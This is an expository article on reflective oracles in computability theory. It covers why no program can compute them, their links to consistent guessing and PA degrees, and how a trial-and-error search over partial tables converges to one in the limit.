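# How computable are reflective oracles, and how well can they be approximated?

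## What a reflective oracle is, and what it means to compute one

A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how programs behave, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. In computability theory, an oracle is a component that a program can consult in a single step, without specifying how the answer is produced. The best-known example is the halting oracle, which takes any program and returns whether it ever stops. No ordinary program can do this. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p and returns, roughly, whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p.

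Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted a reflective oracle for game theory. If two players in a guessing game are programs with access to each other's source code, and each tries to predict the other by running its code, both run forever. A halting oracle does not help, because a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines that also have the oracle. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering some questions at random.

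No program can compute a reflective oracle, but a program can produce guesses that converge to one. Both statements require a careful definition of "compute", because the oracle gives random answers.

### Machines and queries

A probabilistic oracle machine is a program (formally, a Turing machine) that can also flip a fair coin and query an oracle O. A query is a triple (T, x, p), where T is the description of a probabilistic oracle machine, x is a finite string of bits that serves as T's input, and p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle replies with a single bit, which may be random. Every call draws fresh randomness, even when a machine repeats a query. The oracle's behaviour on a query is therefore completely described by the probability that it replies 1, which we write as O(T, x, p).

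P₁(T, x) is the probability that T, run on input x with access to O, halts and outputs 1, and P₀(T, x) is the probability that it halts and outputs 0. The randomness comes from T's coin flips and the oracle's replies. The two probabilities may add up to less than 1 because T may run forever, and 1 − P₁ − P₀ is the probability that T never outputs a bit.

The definition that most later work starts from comes from Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. An oracle O is reflective if two conditions hold for every query (T, x, p):

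1. if P₁(T, x) > p, then O(T, x, p) = 1;
2. if P₀(T, x) > 1 − p, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

When T is certain to halt and output a bit, P₀ equals 1 − P₁, so condition 2 means that the oracle returns 0 whenever P₁ is below p. At P₁ = p neither condition applies, and the oracle can return either bit, at random if necessary. When T might not halt, the range of p for which either bit is allowed is wider. For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 1/3, outputs 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise loops, the oracle must return 1 for every p below 1/3 and 0 for every p above 2/3, but can return either bit for p from 1/3 to 2/3.

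The definition is circular because P₁ and P₀ depend on O whenever T consults it. It requires the oracle as a whole to be consistent, but it doesn't provide a method for working out the replies one at a time.

### The machine that contradicts its own prediction

The obvious way to break such an oracle is to build a machine T that queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite of the reply. The query is (T, ε, 1/2), where ε is the empty string, and T can refer to its own source code by Kleene's recursion theorem. Let a = O(T, ε, 1/2). T outputs 1 exactly when the reply is 0, so P₁ = 1 − a and P₀ = a.

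If a < 1/2, then P₁ > 1/2, so condition 1 requires a = 1, which is a contradiction. If a > 1/2, then P₀ > 1/2, so condition 2 requires a = 0, which is also a contradiction. So a must be 1/2. T then outputs each bit with probability 1/2, which is exactly the threshold, so neither condition applies. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip, so no oracle with purely deterministic replies can be reflective. Fallenstein and colleagues present the machine as a version of the liar paradox, and it reappears in much of the later literature, including *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for multi-agent learning based on the same oracles.

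It is easy to find oracle replies that work for one troublesome machine, but there are infinitely many such machines and they can query the oracle about one another, so it is not obvious that one assignment of replies can satisfy all the conditions at once. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an assignment, a reflective oracle, exists. Their proof treats a table of oracle replies and machine output probabilities as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, maps each point to the set of tables consistent with it, and uses an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to find a point that belongs to its own set. Leike and colleagues note that this argument is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice, so on its own it does not establish how computable the oracle is.

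There are also many reflective oracles, as a small variation on the liar shows. Let T output the oracle's reply to (T, ε, 1/2) unchanged. Now P₁ = a, and the values 0, 1/2 and 1 for a all satisfy both conditions. Each of the three extends to a full reflective oracle, by the second part of the existence theorem. We can therefore ask what holds for all reflective oracles, and separately how computable the best-behaved ones are, but it makes little sense to ask how computable "the" reflective oracle is.

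### Step reflective oracles and completion

The two conditions leave a lot of room where a machine may fail to halt. If T loops forever on x, an oracle could reply 0 at p = 0.2, reply 1 at p = 0.7 and flip coins everywhere else, and still be reflective. A stricter version rules this out. A step reflective oracle has, for every machine T and input x, a single number q with

P₁(T, x) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P₀(T, x),

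such that O(T, x, p) = 1 for all p below q and O(T, x, p) = 0 for all p above q. Only at p = q exactly may it randomise. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, takes this as the definition of "reflective". The idea goes back to a forum post by Benya Fallenstein (2015), *Multibit reflective oracles*, which describes the oracle as pretending that every machine keeps producing output, and as filling in probabilities of its own choosing where the machine in fact stops doing so. (In that post the replies 0 and 1 have the opposite meanings.)

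The number q is the completion of T on input x. The probabilities that T outputs 1 and 0 may sum to less than 1, because T may not halt. The completion divides the non-halting probability between the two outputs, giving 1 probability q and 0 probability 1 − q. If T is certain to halt with a bit, q equals P₁.

A machine with access to the oracle can find q by binary search, without running T. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and queries the oracle about the midpoint. It keeps the upper half if the reply is 1 and the lower half if the reply is 0. Each query halves the interval, so n queries determine q to within 2⁻ⁿ. If a midpoint equals q, the reply is random, but the search still works because q is an endpoint of both halves.

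Under the looser definition, the replies may be random at many thresholds inside the free zone, so the search can end at different points on different runs. Leike and colleagues take the expected value of the end point as the completed probability of the output 1. This works, but a single search no longer gives the completion. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, fix this by writing a new machine that runs the search and outputs 1 with probability equal to the end point. This machine halts with probability 1, so its own free zone is a single point, and a second binary search, on the new machine, returns the expected value.

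The looser definition has a serious problem with machines that have more than two possible outputs, which is why Wyeth and colleagues need the step version. They want machines that output moves in a game, and a game may have any finite number of moves. The oracle then takes queries about each symbol separately and has a threshold for each one. With two symbols, a single threshold is enough, since the probability of 0 is one minus the probability of 1. With three symbols and a machine that never halts, the looser conditions, applied to each symbol in turn, allow an oracle to switch at 0.9 for all three, which would give "probabilities" that sum to 2.7. So Wyeth and colleagues require each symbol's threshold to be at least as large as the true probability of that symbol, and the thresholds to sum to 1. They also proved that such oracles exist, by the same fixed-point method.

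A reflective oracle assigns a completion to each program rather than to each behaviour, so two programs with identical output probabilities can have different completions under the same oracle if both sometimes fail to halt.

### Three levels of computability for real numbers

An oracle's reply probabilities are real numbers, and a program cannot in general print a real number, only rational approximations to it. The levels of computability differ in how much a program can guarantee about its approximations. Let f be a function that assigns a real number to each input x.

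The function f is computable to any set precision if some program, given x and a whole number k, returns a rational number within 1/k of f(x). Wyeth and colleagues call this "estimable" because they find "computable" ambiguous. For example, suppose a machine T makes no oracle calls and, with probability 1, halts and outputs a bit. The probability that T outputs 1 is then computable to any set precision. A program can run T on every sequence of coin flips up to some length and add up the probabilities of the runs that have output 1 and, separately, of those that have output 0. As the length grows, the sum of the two totals approaches 1. Once the sum reaches 1 − 1/(2k), neither total can grow by more than 1/(2k), so the program can stop and return the total for output 1.

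A weaker guarantee is that f is approximable from below, meaning that a program produces rational numbers that never decrease and that converge to f(x), but the program may be unable to bound how far they are from f(x). Halting probabilities are approximable in this way. For example, number all programs 1, 2, 3, ..., and let c be the sum of 2⁻ᵉ over every e such that program e halts on input e. Running all these computations in parallel, and adding 2⁻ᵉ whenever program e halts, gives a rising sequence of rational numbers with limit c. *Subshifts on groups and computable analysis* (2025) uses essentially this sum as its example.

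Yet no program can compute c to every requested precision. If one could, a program could also decide whether program e halts on e. It would compute a rational number u less than 2⁻ᵉ above c, then run the rising sequence until the sum came within 2⁻ᵉ of u. The sum would then be less than 2⁻ᵉ short of c, so if program e had not already halted, it never would, because its contribution of 2⁻ᵉ would carry the sum past c. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

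The number c is also an output probability. Consider a machine that flips a coin until the first head, notes the number e of that flip (which happens with probability 2⁻ᵉ), runs program e on input e and outputs 1 if it halts. Its P₁ is c, so true output probabilities can be uncomputable even for machines that never query an oracle. However, a reflective oracle does not have to reveal c. Because this machine never outputs 0, its free zone runs from c to 1, so the oracle may reply 1 to every query about it.

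The weakest of the three guarantees is convergence alone. The function f is limit-computable if there is a program that returns a rational number for each x and k, and these numbers converge to f(x) as k grows. They may move up and down on the way, and the program need not indicate when they are close. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare this to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point to give its current answer.

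Their paper also gives a natural example that needs this level. Solomonoff's prior assigns to a string x the probability that a fixed universal machine, fed with coin flips, prints something that begins with x. It is approximable from below. To predict the next symbol, one divides the value for the longer string by the value for the shorter one. The approximations to both values increase, so their ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter list these conditional probabilities as limit-computable but not approximable from below or from above.

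### The arithmetical hierarchy and the limit lemma

Logicians have a parallel classification for yes-or-no questions, the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks a question by how many alternations of "there is" and "for all" must precede a computable test to state it. A set of numbers is Σ⁰₁ if a number k belongs to it exactly when there is an n such that a computable test on k and n succeeds. The standard example is the set of programs that halt, where n is the number of steps. A set is Π⁰₁ if its complement is Σ⁰₁, so its membership condition begins with "for all n" instead. The set of programs that never halt is Π⁰₁. A program can confirm membership in a Σ⁰₁ set and refute membership in a Π⁰₁ set after a finite but unpredictable time. A set is decidable exactly when it is both Σ⁰₁ and Π⁰₁.

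One level up, the condition for membership in a Σ⁰₂ set has the form "there is an m such that for all n", and for a Π⁰₂ set it has the form "for all m there is an n". A set is Δ⁰₂ if it is both Σ⁰₂ and Π⁰₂.

The two classifications are connected through the rational numbers on either side of a real number. A real number is approximable from below exactly when the set of rationals smaller than it is Σ⁰₁ (*Computable Ergodic Optimisation*, 2026). By the limit lemma, a function from whole numbers to whole numbers is limit-computable if and only if a program with a halting oracle can compute it. By Post's theorem, the sets decidable with a halting oracle are exactly the Δ⁰₂ sets. So for yes-or-no questions, "limit-computable", "computable from the halting problem" and "Δ⁰₂" are equivalent.

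*The Limit Lemma* (2022), a set of Dartmouth lecture notes, gives a short proof of both directions. Suppose a program computes f(n) with a halting oracle. We can guess f(n) at stage s by replacing the oracle with the list of programs that have halted within s steps and running the computation for s steps. The real computation consults the oracle only finitely often, so from some stage on the list answers all of those queries correctly and the guess stays correct. For the other direction, suppose the guesses g(n, s) converge to f(n). Whether the guess ever changes after stage s is a Σ⁰₁ question, since a program could search for the change, so a halting oracle can answer it. To compute f(n), we ask about stage 1, stage 2 and so on until the answer is no, then output the guess at that stage.

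For real numbers, the guesses may never settle on one value, but a slightly modified version of the lemma still holds. A real number is the limit of a computable sequence of rationals if and only if a program with a halting oracle can compute it to any given precision, a result that Ziegler's *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* credits to Ho. The program asks the halting oracle whether any later guess differs from the current one by more than 2⁻ᵐ. If the answer is no, the current guess is within 2⁻ᵐ of the limit, an error bound that a limit computation alone does not provide.

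Leike and Hutter formally define a function f as limit computable if the set of pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q is Δ⁰₂. This is stricter than requiring computable guesses that converge to f(x) when f(x) can equal q exactly. A standard example, not theirs, shows the difference. Let f(e) be 2⁻ⁿ if program e halts on exactly n inputs, and 0 if it halts on infinitely many. Counting the inputs on which the program has halted so far gives guesses that converge to f(e). But f(e) > 0 means that program e halts on only finitely many inputs, and the set of such programs is Σ⁰₂ but not Δ⁰₂, so f does not meet Leike and Hutter's definition. Reflective oracles routinely take exact rational values, such as 1/2 for the liar machine, so convergence is the safer definition, and Leike and colleagues use it in the 2016 paper.

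### What it means to compute an oracle

An oracle is a function from queries to real numbers between 0 and 1, and a program can list all the queries. A program computes an oracle O to any set precision if it takes any query (T, x, p) and any error bound and returns a rational number within that bound of O(T, x, p). A program limit-computes O if its guesses converge to O(T, x, p) on every query.

A machine that calls the oracle receives only one random bit, but a program that computes the oracle has to output the probability that this bit is 1. For a step reflective oracle, these probabilities are all 0 or 1, except possibly at one threshold for each machine and input. The program still has to place the threshold correctly for every machine, including machines that consult the oracle about themselves. No reflective oracle, step or otherwise, is computable to any set precision. At least one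 is limit-computable, and by the limit lemma a program with a halting oracle could compute that one as precisely as desired.

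## Why no program can compute a reflective oracle

The liar machine queries the oracle for one random bit and outputs the opposite. If a program could compute the oracle, a machine could instead calculate the probability that the bit is 1, without using randomness, and output the opposite of its own prediction.

Suppose a program A takes any query and returns a rational number within 1/3 of the oracle's answer probability. Let D be the machine that runs A on the query (D, ε, 1/2), gets a number r, and outputs 0 if r > 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D flips no coins and never calls the oracle, and A always halts, so D outputs the same bit on every run.

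- If that bit is 1, then P₁ = 1, so condition 1 requires O(D, ε, 1/2) = 1. Then r is at least 2/3, so D outputs 0.
- If that bit is 0, then P₀ = 1, so condition 2 requires O(D, ε, 1/2) = 0. Then r is at most 1/3, so D outputs 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so A does not exist. D cannot avoid the contradiction as the liar machine does, because D's output is certain, so its output probability is never at the threshold. Leike and colleagues use a machine of this kind, with the same precision of 1/3, to prove that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles. They remark that a similar argument shows that reflective oracles are uncomputable.

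The proof works for any error bound below 1/2, so no program can guarantee an error smaller than 1/2 on all queries. It fails at 1/2 because the program that returns 1/2 for every query is never off by more than 1/2.

Letting A flip coins doesn't help. Suppose A's output is within 1/10 of the true value with probability at least 2/3. A deterministic program can work through A's possible coin sequences until it finds an interval of length 1/4 that contains A's output with probability more than 1/2. It can do this because it can compute the probability of each coin sequence. The interval must contain an output within 1/10 of the true value, so its midpoint is within 1/8 + 1/10 < 1/3 of the true value.

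### Consistent guessing

D never consults the oracle, so the oracle's answers are uncomputable even for queries about ordinary programs. Let M be an ordinary program that either outputs a bit or runs forever, and consider the query (M, ε, 1/2). If M outputs 1, the oracle must answer 1, and if M outputs 0, it must answer 0. If M runs forever, the oracle can answer anything. So if we estimate O(M, ε, 1/2) to within 1/3 and round the estimate to 0 or 1, we get a bit that agrees with M's output whenever M has one.

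In the blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Scott Aaronson named the task of producing such bits the consistent guessing problem. A solver must always halt and answer yes or no for every program. If the program halts, the answer must match its output, but the solver doesn't have to determine which programs halt. Solving the halting problem does require determining this, and Taylor (2024) proved in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* that consistent guessing is strictly easier.

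Consistent guessing is still uncomputable. Suppose a program P solves it. Then we can build a program Q that takes the description of a program M, uses P to guess what M outputs when run on its own description, and outputs the opposite bit. Q always halts, because P does. When Q runs on its own description, it outputs some bit b. P's guess must then be b, so Q outputs 1 − b, which is a contradiction. A reader of Aaronson's post pointed out that Kleene's 1967 textbook has essentially the same argument.

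This gives a second proof that no reflective oracle is computable. Unlike the first, it also shows that every reflective oracle solves a problem that logicians have studied for decades under a different name.

### PA degrees

Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, leaves some sentences undecided. A complete consistent extension of PA is a set of sentences that contains PA's theorems, contains either the sentence or its negation for each sentence of arithmetic, and implies no contradiction. Rosser's 1936 strengthening of Gödel's theorem implies that no program can compute such a set.

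Aaronson's post derives Rosser's theorem from consistent guessing. Given a complete consistent extension of PA and a program M, one can search for a proof in the extension of "M outputs 1" or of its negation. The search ends because the extension is complete. If M outputs a bit, the answer is right, because PA can prove the result of any finite run and a wrong answer would contradict that proof. So anything that computes a complete consistent extension of PA also solves consistent guessing.

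The reverse is also true, by a construction in the chapter *Peano Arithmetic and Π⁰₁-Classes* of the textbook *Turing Computability* (Soare, 2016). The construction goes through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time, keeping a finite list F of the decisions so far. For the next sentence ψ, it uses a program that searches in parallel for a contradiction from PA, F and ψ and for a contradiction from PA, F and not-ψ. The program outputs 1 if it finds a contradiction with ψ first, and 0 if it finds one with not-ψ first. The construction then takes a consistent guess about this program, rejecting ψ if the guess is 1 and accepting it if the guess is 0.

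As long as F is consistent with PA, at least one of the two choices is safe. If only one is safe, the search halts and the guess has to be right. If both are safe, the search runs forever, but either guess is safe. So the list stays consistent at every stage and eventually decides every sentence.

Two sets have the same Turing degree, or level of computing power, if each can be computed from the other. A PA degree is the degree of some complete consistent extension of PA. Soare credits Robert Solovay with proving that any degree that can compute such an extension is also the degree of one. The proof modifies the construction above so that every second sentence is one that the list so far leaves undecided. The list stays consistent whether that sentence or its negation is added, so the choice can store one bit of any extra information.

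The construction works for any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, not just PA, and the reverse search needs only a theory that can describe finite runs of programs. PA degrees are useful because, by another equivalent condition in Soare's theorem, each computes a member of every nonempty effectively closed class. Such a class is a set of infinite bit sequences for which a program can detect any non-member in finite time. The completions of PA form such a class because a program can eventually find any contradiction.

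So anything that gives a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3 has PA degree. Conversely, every PA degree can compute some reflective oracle.

### Reading values and receiving samples

All of this assumes value access, meaning the ability to read O(T, x, p) to any precision. A probabilistic oracle machine has sampling access, meaning it receives only the oracle's random replies.

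A machine with sampling access can estimate a query's probability by repeating the query and averaging the answers. After 1,000 calls, the average is within 0.05 of the true probability more than 98% of the time, and more calls make it as accurate and reliable as desired. But the average varies between runs, and for some queries no method can remove this variation.

Suppose a machine S with sampling access to O returns, for every query, a number within 1/3 of O's answer probability, and returns the same number on every run. Let D be as before, but have it run S instead of A. D now consults the oracle, but its output is still certain, so the oracle must answer 0 or 1 about D, and the same two contradictions follow. Therefore no procedure with a determinate output can recover a reflective oracle's answer probabilities by sampling it. Wyeth and colleagues make the related point that a machine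 cannot determine the threshold exactly, because the oracle may randomise there.

Suppose instead that S's output may vary between runs, and is within 1/3 of the truth with probability at least 2/3. Let s be the probability that S returns a number above 1/2 when D runs it. D then outputs 0 with probability s. If s were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0, so S would return a number above 1/2 at most a third of the time. If s were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1, so S would return a number above 1/2 at least two thirds of the time. Both cases are contradictory, so s is exactly 1/2. For example, let D query the oracle about itself 1,001 times and output the opposite of the majority answer. The oracle must then answer 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The average of its answers will be close to 1/2, but is equally likely to be above or below it.

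The method that removed the coin flips from A doesn't work on S, because it needs the probability of each random sequence. For the oracle's replies, those probabilities are the numbers S is meant to find. Wyeth and colleagues run into the same problem, noting that a machine's output probabilities can always be approximated from below if it has no oracle, but that this is no longer clear if it has a probabilistic one. They therefore call the latter probabilities "O-sampled" and drop the 2016 paper's term, which suggested that approximation from below was always possible.

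For yes-or-no questions, on the other hand, the oracle itself can remove the randomness. If a machine H with sampling access gives the right bit on input x with probability above 1/2, then by the definition of a reflective oracle, the single query (H, x, 1/2) returns that bit with certainty. Whether an answer probability is above 1/2 is also a yes-or-no question, but when the probability is exactly 1/2, sampling may give both replies with equal probability.

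### Oracles without a simplest description

A name of O is any function that takes a query and an error bound and returns a rational number within that bound of O's answer probability. Value access means access to a name. An oracle has many names, because there are many ways to approximate the same numbers, and some names carry extra information in their choice of approximations. If every other name could compute some particular name, that name would carry no extra information, and its degree would measure the oracle's difficulty.

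A single real number always has a simplest name, which can be computed from its binary expansion, but an infinite list of real numbers may not have one. Miller (2004) proved this in *Degrees of Unsolvability of Continuous Functions* while answering a question of Pour-El and Lempp about whether every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a simplest name. Miller used a fixed-point theorem to construct a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that includes every number in that range that can be computed from every one of the list's names. No list with this property has a simplest name.

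Reflective oracles appeared about a decade later, and no published source seems to connect them with Miller's result. But every reflective oracle, written as a list of its answer probabilities, has Miller's property. The proof has two steps.

First, suppose a machine with sampling access to O can output 1 with probability exactly x and 0 otherwise. Let E be a machine that flips a fair coin. On heads, it queries the oracle about (E, ε, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the reply. On tails, it outputs 1 with probability x. If a is the oracle's answer probability for this query, then

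P₁ = (1 − a)/2 + x/2 = 1/2 + (x − a)/2.

If a < x, then P₁ > 1/2, so a must be 1, which is impossible because x is at most 1. If a > x, then P₀ > 1/2, so a must be 0, which is also impossible. So a = x, and x is on the list.

Second, suppose every name of O can compute x. We need a machine that outputs 1 with probability exactly x. If x is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, coin flips are enough. Otherwise x has a single binary expansion, and every name can compute its digits. Miller proved that one program then works for all names. A machine can run that program and use repeated sampling to produce each approximation the program needs, taking more samples each time so that the total chance of any error stays below 1/3. This gives the nth digit of x with probability above 2/3, so one further query to the oracle gives that digit with certainty. The machine we need can then generate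 a random number by flipping coins for its digits, compare it with x, and output 1 if the random number is smaller, which happens with probability exactly x.

Now suppose O had a simplest name. Miller's diagonal argument uses that name to compute a number that isn't on the list. We start with the interval from 0 to 1. At step n, we approximate the nth value on the list and compare it with the middle of the current interval. If the approximation is above the middle, we keep the lowest third of the interval, and otherwise we keep the highest third. If the approximation is close enough, the third we keep excludes the nth value. The intervals shrink to a number x that differs from every value on the list. But every name computes the simplest name, so every name also computes x, and x has to be on the list. This is a contradiction, so no reflective oracle has a simplest name, and no single Turing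 degree measures how hard a reflective oracle is to compute.

The diagonal argument still works for each name separately, but different names can lead to different numbers. When a value is near the middle of an interval, one name may put it in the upper half and another in the lower half.

Miller also proved that if a list has no simplest name, some set of PA degree can be computed from every one of its names. Together with the sampling argument above, this means that for every reflective oracle there is a machine whose consistent guess for each program is the same on every run, even where the oracle's direct reply is a coin flip.

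Levin's neutral measures behave similarly. A neutral measure is a probability distribution over infinite bit sequences for which every sequence passes all the tests for being a typical random outcome. Day and Miller, in *Randomness for Non-Computable Measures*, show that for any given name of the distribution, following the less likely branches produces a sequence that the distribution effectively rules out, but no sequence fails the tests for all names at once. They prove that neutral measures have no simplest name and that every PA degree computes a neutral measure. They also note that all known existence proofs rely on a fixed-point theorem or something equivalent.

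Reflective oracles also differ from a third kind of object, the "self-PA" oracles studied in *PA Relative to an Enumeration Oracle* by Goh, Kalimullin and colleagues. These oracles only list the members of a set, in any order, without indicating what is missing, yet they can produce a member of every nonempty class that is effectively closed relative to themselves. An ordinary oracle with fixed yes-or-no answers can never do this. Self-PA oracles always compute sets of PA degree, as do lists of real numbers without a simplest name, but the paper shows that no list of real numbers is self-PA. The reason is close to the argument about D. For any list of real numbers, there is a nonempty class, effectively closed relative to the list, whose members each give complete information about it. A self-PA list could compute a member of that class, and so would have a simplest name. It would then be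 equivalent to an ordinary oracle, which is never self-PA.

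## How a reflective oracle is computed in the limit

A program can search for a reflective oracle by trying finite tables of answers and discarding any that a finite computation contradicts. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that the tables converge to a reflective oracle. The method depends on how the definition of a reflective oracle treats machines that may not halt, and it would not have worked under an earlier version of that definition.

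### From the forum posts to the theorem

The idea first appeared on the forum in Benya Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014), which described agents that predict one another using a device that judges logical sentences rather than programs. Paul Christiano commented that few readers would follow this version, and that he and Scott Aaronson had discussed a similar model, closer to computer science, in March 2013. Fallenstein then rewrote the model in terms of programs.

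In *Forum Digest*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2015) summarised how the definition changed over the following months. In the first version for programs, the oracle had to return 0 for every program that does not halt under all possible oracles. This rule makes the oracle too powerful to be limit-computable. Given an ordinary program e, let T pick a whole number n ≥ 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, run e on n, and output 1 if the run ends. If e halts on every input, T outputs 1 with probability 1, so the oracle must return 1 to the query (T, ε, 1/2). If e runs forever on some input, T sometimes fails to halt, so the oracle must return 0. The oracle therefore decides which programs halt on every input. This set is Π⁰₂ but not Δ⁰₂, so no limit computation can decide it.

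In January 2015, Fallenstein dropped this rule and gave the oracle some freedom in answering questions about machines that may not halt. jessicata notes that this made it much simpler to define Solomonoff induction with the oracle. It also made the search possible, because an oracle is now wrong only if some machine outputs a bit with too high a probability, which sufficiently long finite runs of the machine reveal. Under the old rule, an oracle could be wrong because some program never halts, which no finite computation can reveal in general.

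Fallenstein and colleagues then proved that a reflective oracle exists, but their proof did not show how to find one. Wyeth and colleagues recall that the completed probabilities seemed as if they might lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

Fallenstein and colleagues gave a constructive method for some finite sets of queries. The machines in the set may only ask queries that are also in the set, and each can make at most B calls. For n queries, they construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. The first n players represent the oracle's answers. Player i receives p for choosing 0 and, on average, P₁ for choosing 1, where p and P₁ are the threshold and the true output probability for query i. In a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, player i therefore chooses 1 if P₁ > p and 0 if P₁ < p, as a reflective oracle must. A machine may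 repeat a query, and each call needs fresh randomness, so the other players play a variant of matching pennies that forces some of them to copy the probabilities of the first n players independently.

Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria therefore finds the answers to such a set of queries. But the set of all queries is infinite, and there is no limit on the number of calls.

Leike and colleagues found a method that covers all queries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where two of the three authors worked, announced the result in *New paper* (2016) and listed limit-computability among the paper's main novelties. The theorem also appears in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Wyeth and colleagues later corrected a detail of the proof and extended it to step reflective oracles and to machines with more than two possible outputs. The proof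 below uses their correction but starts with the looser definition and two outputs.

### Partial oracles

A program can list all queries as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. A k-partial oracle is a table that assigns each of the first k queries a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ from 0 to 1. As k grows, the table covers more queries and the possible values get closer together. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ such tables, which is 3 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2 and 729 for k = 3.

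Leike and colleagues write that there are exactly two 1-partial oracles, and both the thesis and Wyeth and colleagues repeat this. There are three, because the value of the first query can be 0, 1/2 or 1. (Wyeth and colleagues use a separate table for each output symbol, so under their definition the number is 3 to the power of the number of symbols.) The miscount doesn't affect the proof, which only needs the number to be finite.

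To test a k-partial oracle, we run machines with the table in place of the oracle. The run of machine T on input x follows three rules:

1. The run ends after k steps at the latest.
2. If T asks a query that comes after qₖ in the list, the run ends without output.
3. If T asks one of the first k queries, and the table gives it the value v, T receives the reply 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and the reply 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ. Otherwise the run ends without output.

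If one of these probabilities is negative, we replace it with 0. For example, if k = 3 and v = 3/8, T receives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/2, and the run ends without output with probability 1/4.

Let P₁⁽ᵏ⁾(T, x) and P₀⁽ᵏ⁾(T, x) be the probabilities that such a run outputs 1 and 0. A program can calculate both exactly. Each step involves at most one coin flip or oracle call, so at most 2ᵏ different runs reach an output, each with a rational probability.

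The third rule ensures that these probabilities are never too high. Suppose every value in the table is within 2⁻ᵏ of the answer probability of some full oracle O. Then T receives each reply with at most the probability that O would give it. Each run that reaches an output is therefore at most as likely as it would be with O, and the first two rules can only remove outputs. So

P₁⁽ᵏ⁾(T, x) ≤ P₁(T, x) and P₀⁽ᵏ⁾(T, x) ≤ P₀(T, x),

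where the probabilities on the right are those with O.

### The test that each table has to pass

A k-partial oracle is partially reflective if it satisfies the two conditions for a reflective oracle on the first k queries, with the true output probabilities replaced by those of the k-step runs. For each query (T, x, p) among the first k:

1. if P₁⁽ᵏ⁾(T, x) > p, the table's value is 1;
2. if P₀⁽ᵏ⁾(T, x) > 1 − p, the table's value is 0.

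A program can check this in finite time by calculating the probabilities for the k machines and inputs concerned.

If O is a reflective oracle, rounding its answer probabilities on the first k queries to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ gives a partially reflective table for every k. Suppose P₁⁽ᵏ⁾(T, x) > p for one of these queries. The k-step runs never overestimate P₁(T, x), so P₁(T, x) > p and O answers 1 with certainty. Rounding leaves the value 1 unchanged, so the table satisfies condition 1. The argument for condition 2 is the same.

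This argument needs the underestimate. To see why, consider a version of the liar machine with a different threshold. L queries the oracle on (L, ε, 2/3) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability a, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. As with the original liar, the output probability must equal the threshold, so 1 − a = 2/3 and a = 1/3.

Suppose the runs used the table's value v without subtracting anything. If v were below 1/3, L would output 1 with probability above 2/3, so the test would require v = 1. If v were above 1/3, L would output 0 with probability above 1/3, so the test would require v = 0. Both cases are contradictory, which leaves only v = 1/3, and no multiple of 2⁻ᵏ equals 1/3. Every table would therefore fail once k was large enough to include this query and let L finish.

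When we subtract 2⁻ᵏ from each reply probability, the test accepts any v within 2⁻ᵏ of 1/3. The grid always contains exactly two such values. At k = 10, they are 341/1024 and 342/1024.

### The search

The search builds a sequence of tables, each refining the one before. A (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial oracle if their values on the first k queries differ by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is one step of the finer grid. For example, a value of 1/2 at k = 1 can become 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 at k = 2.

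The tables we get by rounding a reflective oracle O form an infinite chain, each extending the last. Rounding a value to the grid for k moves it by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, and rounding the same value to the grid for k + 1 moves it by at most half as much. The two rounded values therefore differ by at most one and a half steps of the finer grid. Since both lie on that grid, they differ by at most one step.

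The program doesn't have O, so it searches for a chain by trial and error. It starts with a partially reflective 1-partial oracle. At each stage it tries the extensions of its current table in a fixed order and moves to the first partially reflective one. If it runs out of extensions, it goes back one stage and continues with the next table there.

Suppose, for example, that q₁ is the query (T, ε, 1/2), where T ignores the oracle and outputs 1 after exactly ten steps. The correct answer is 1, but the search may start with 0, because no run of fewer than ten steps contradicts it. The value can then rise by at most 1/4 at stage 2, 1/8 at stage 3 and so on, so it stays below 1/2. At stage 10 the run outputs 1 and the test requires the value to be 1. No table in this part of the search can satisfy that, so the program eventually goes back to stage 1. If it tries 1/2 next, it fails again, because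 the value can rise to at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ at stage k, so the search can succeed only with a starting value of 1.

The program changes its choice at each stage only finitely often. It abandons a table only after trying everything that the table leads to. Some 1-partial oracle starts an infinite chain, because a reflective oracle exists. The program therefore eventually reaches a 1-partial oracle that leads to infinitely many partially reflective tables, and it never abandons that one. This table has only finitely many extensions, so at least one of them also leads to infinitely many tables. The program eventually settles on such an extension at stage 2, and the same argument applies at every later stage.

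Leike and colleagues describe this as a tree search, but Wyeth and colleagues observe that different paths can lead to the same table, which cannot happen in a tree. At stage 2, for instance, the value 1/4 extends both 0 and 1/2. The search still works, and the program can save time by skipping any table it has already exhausted.

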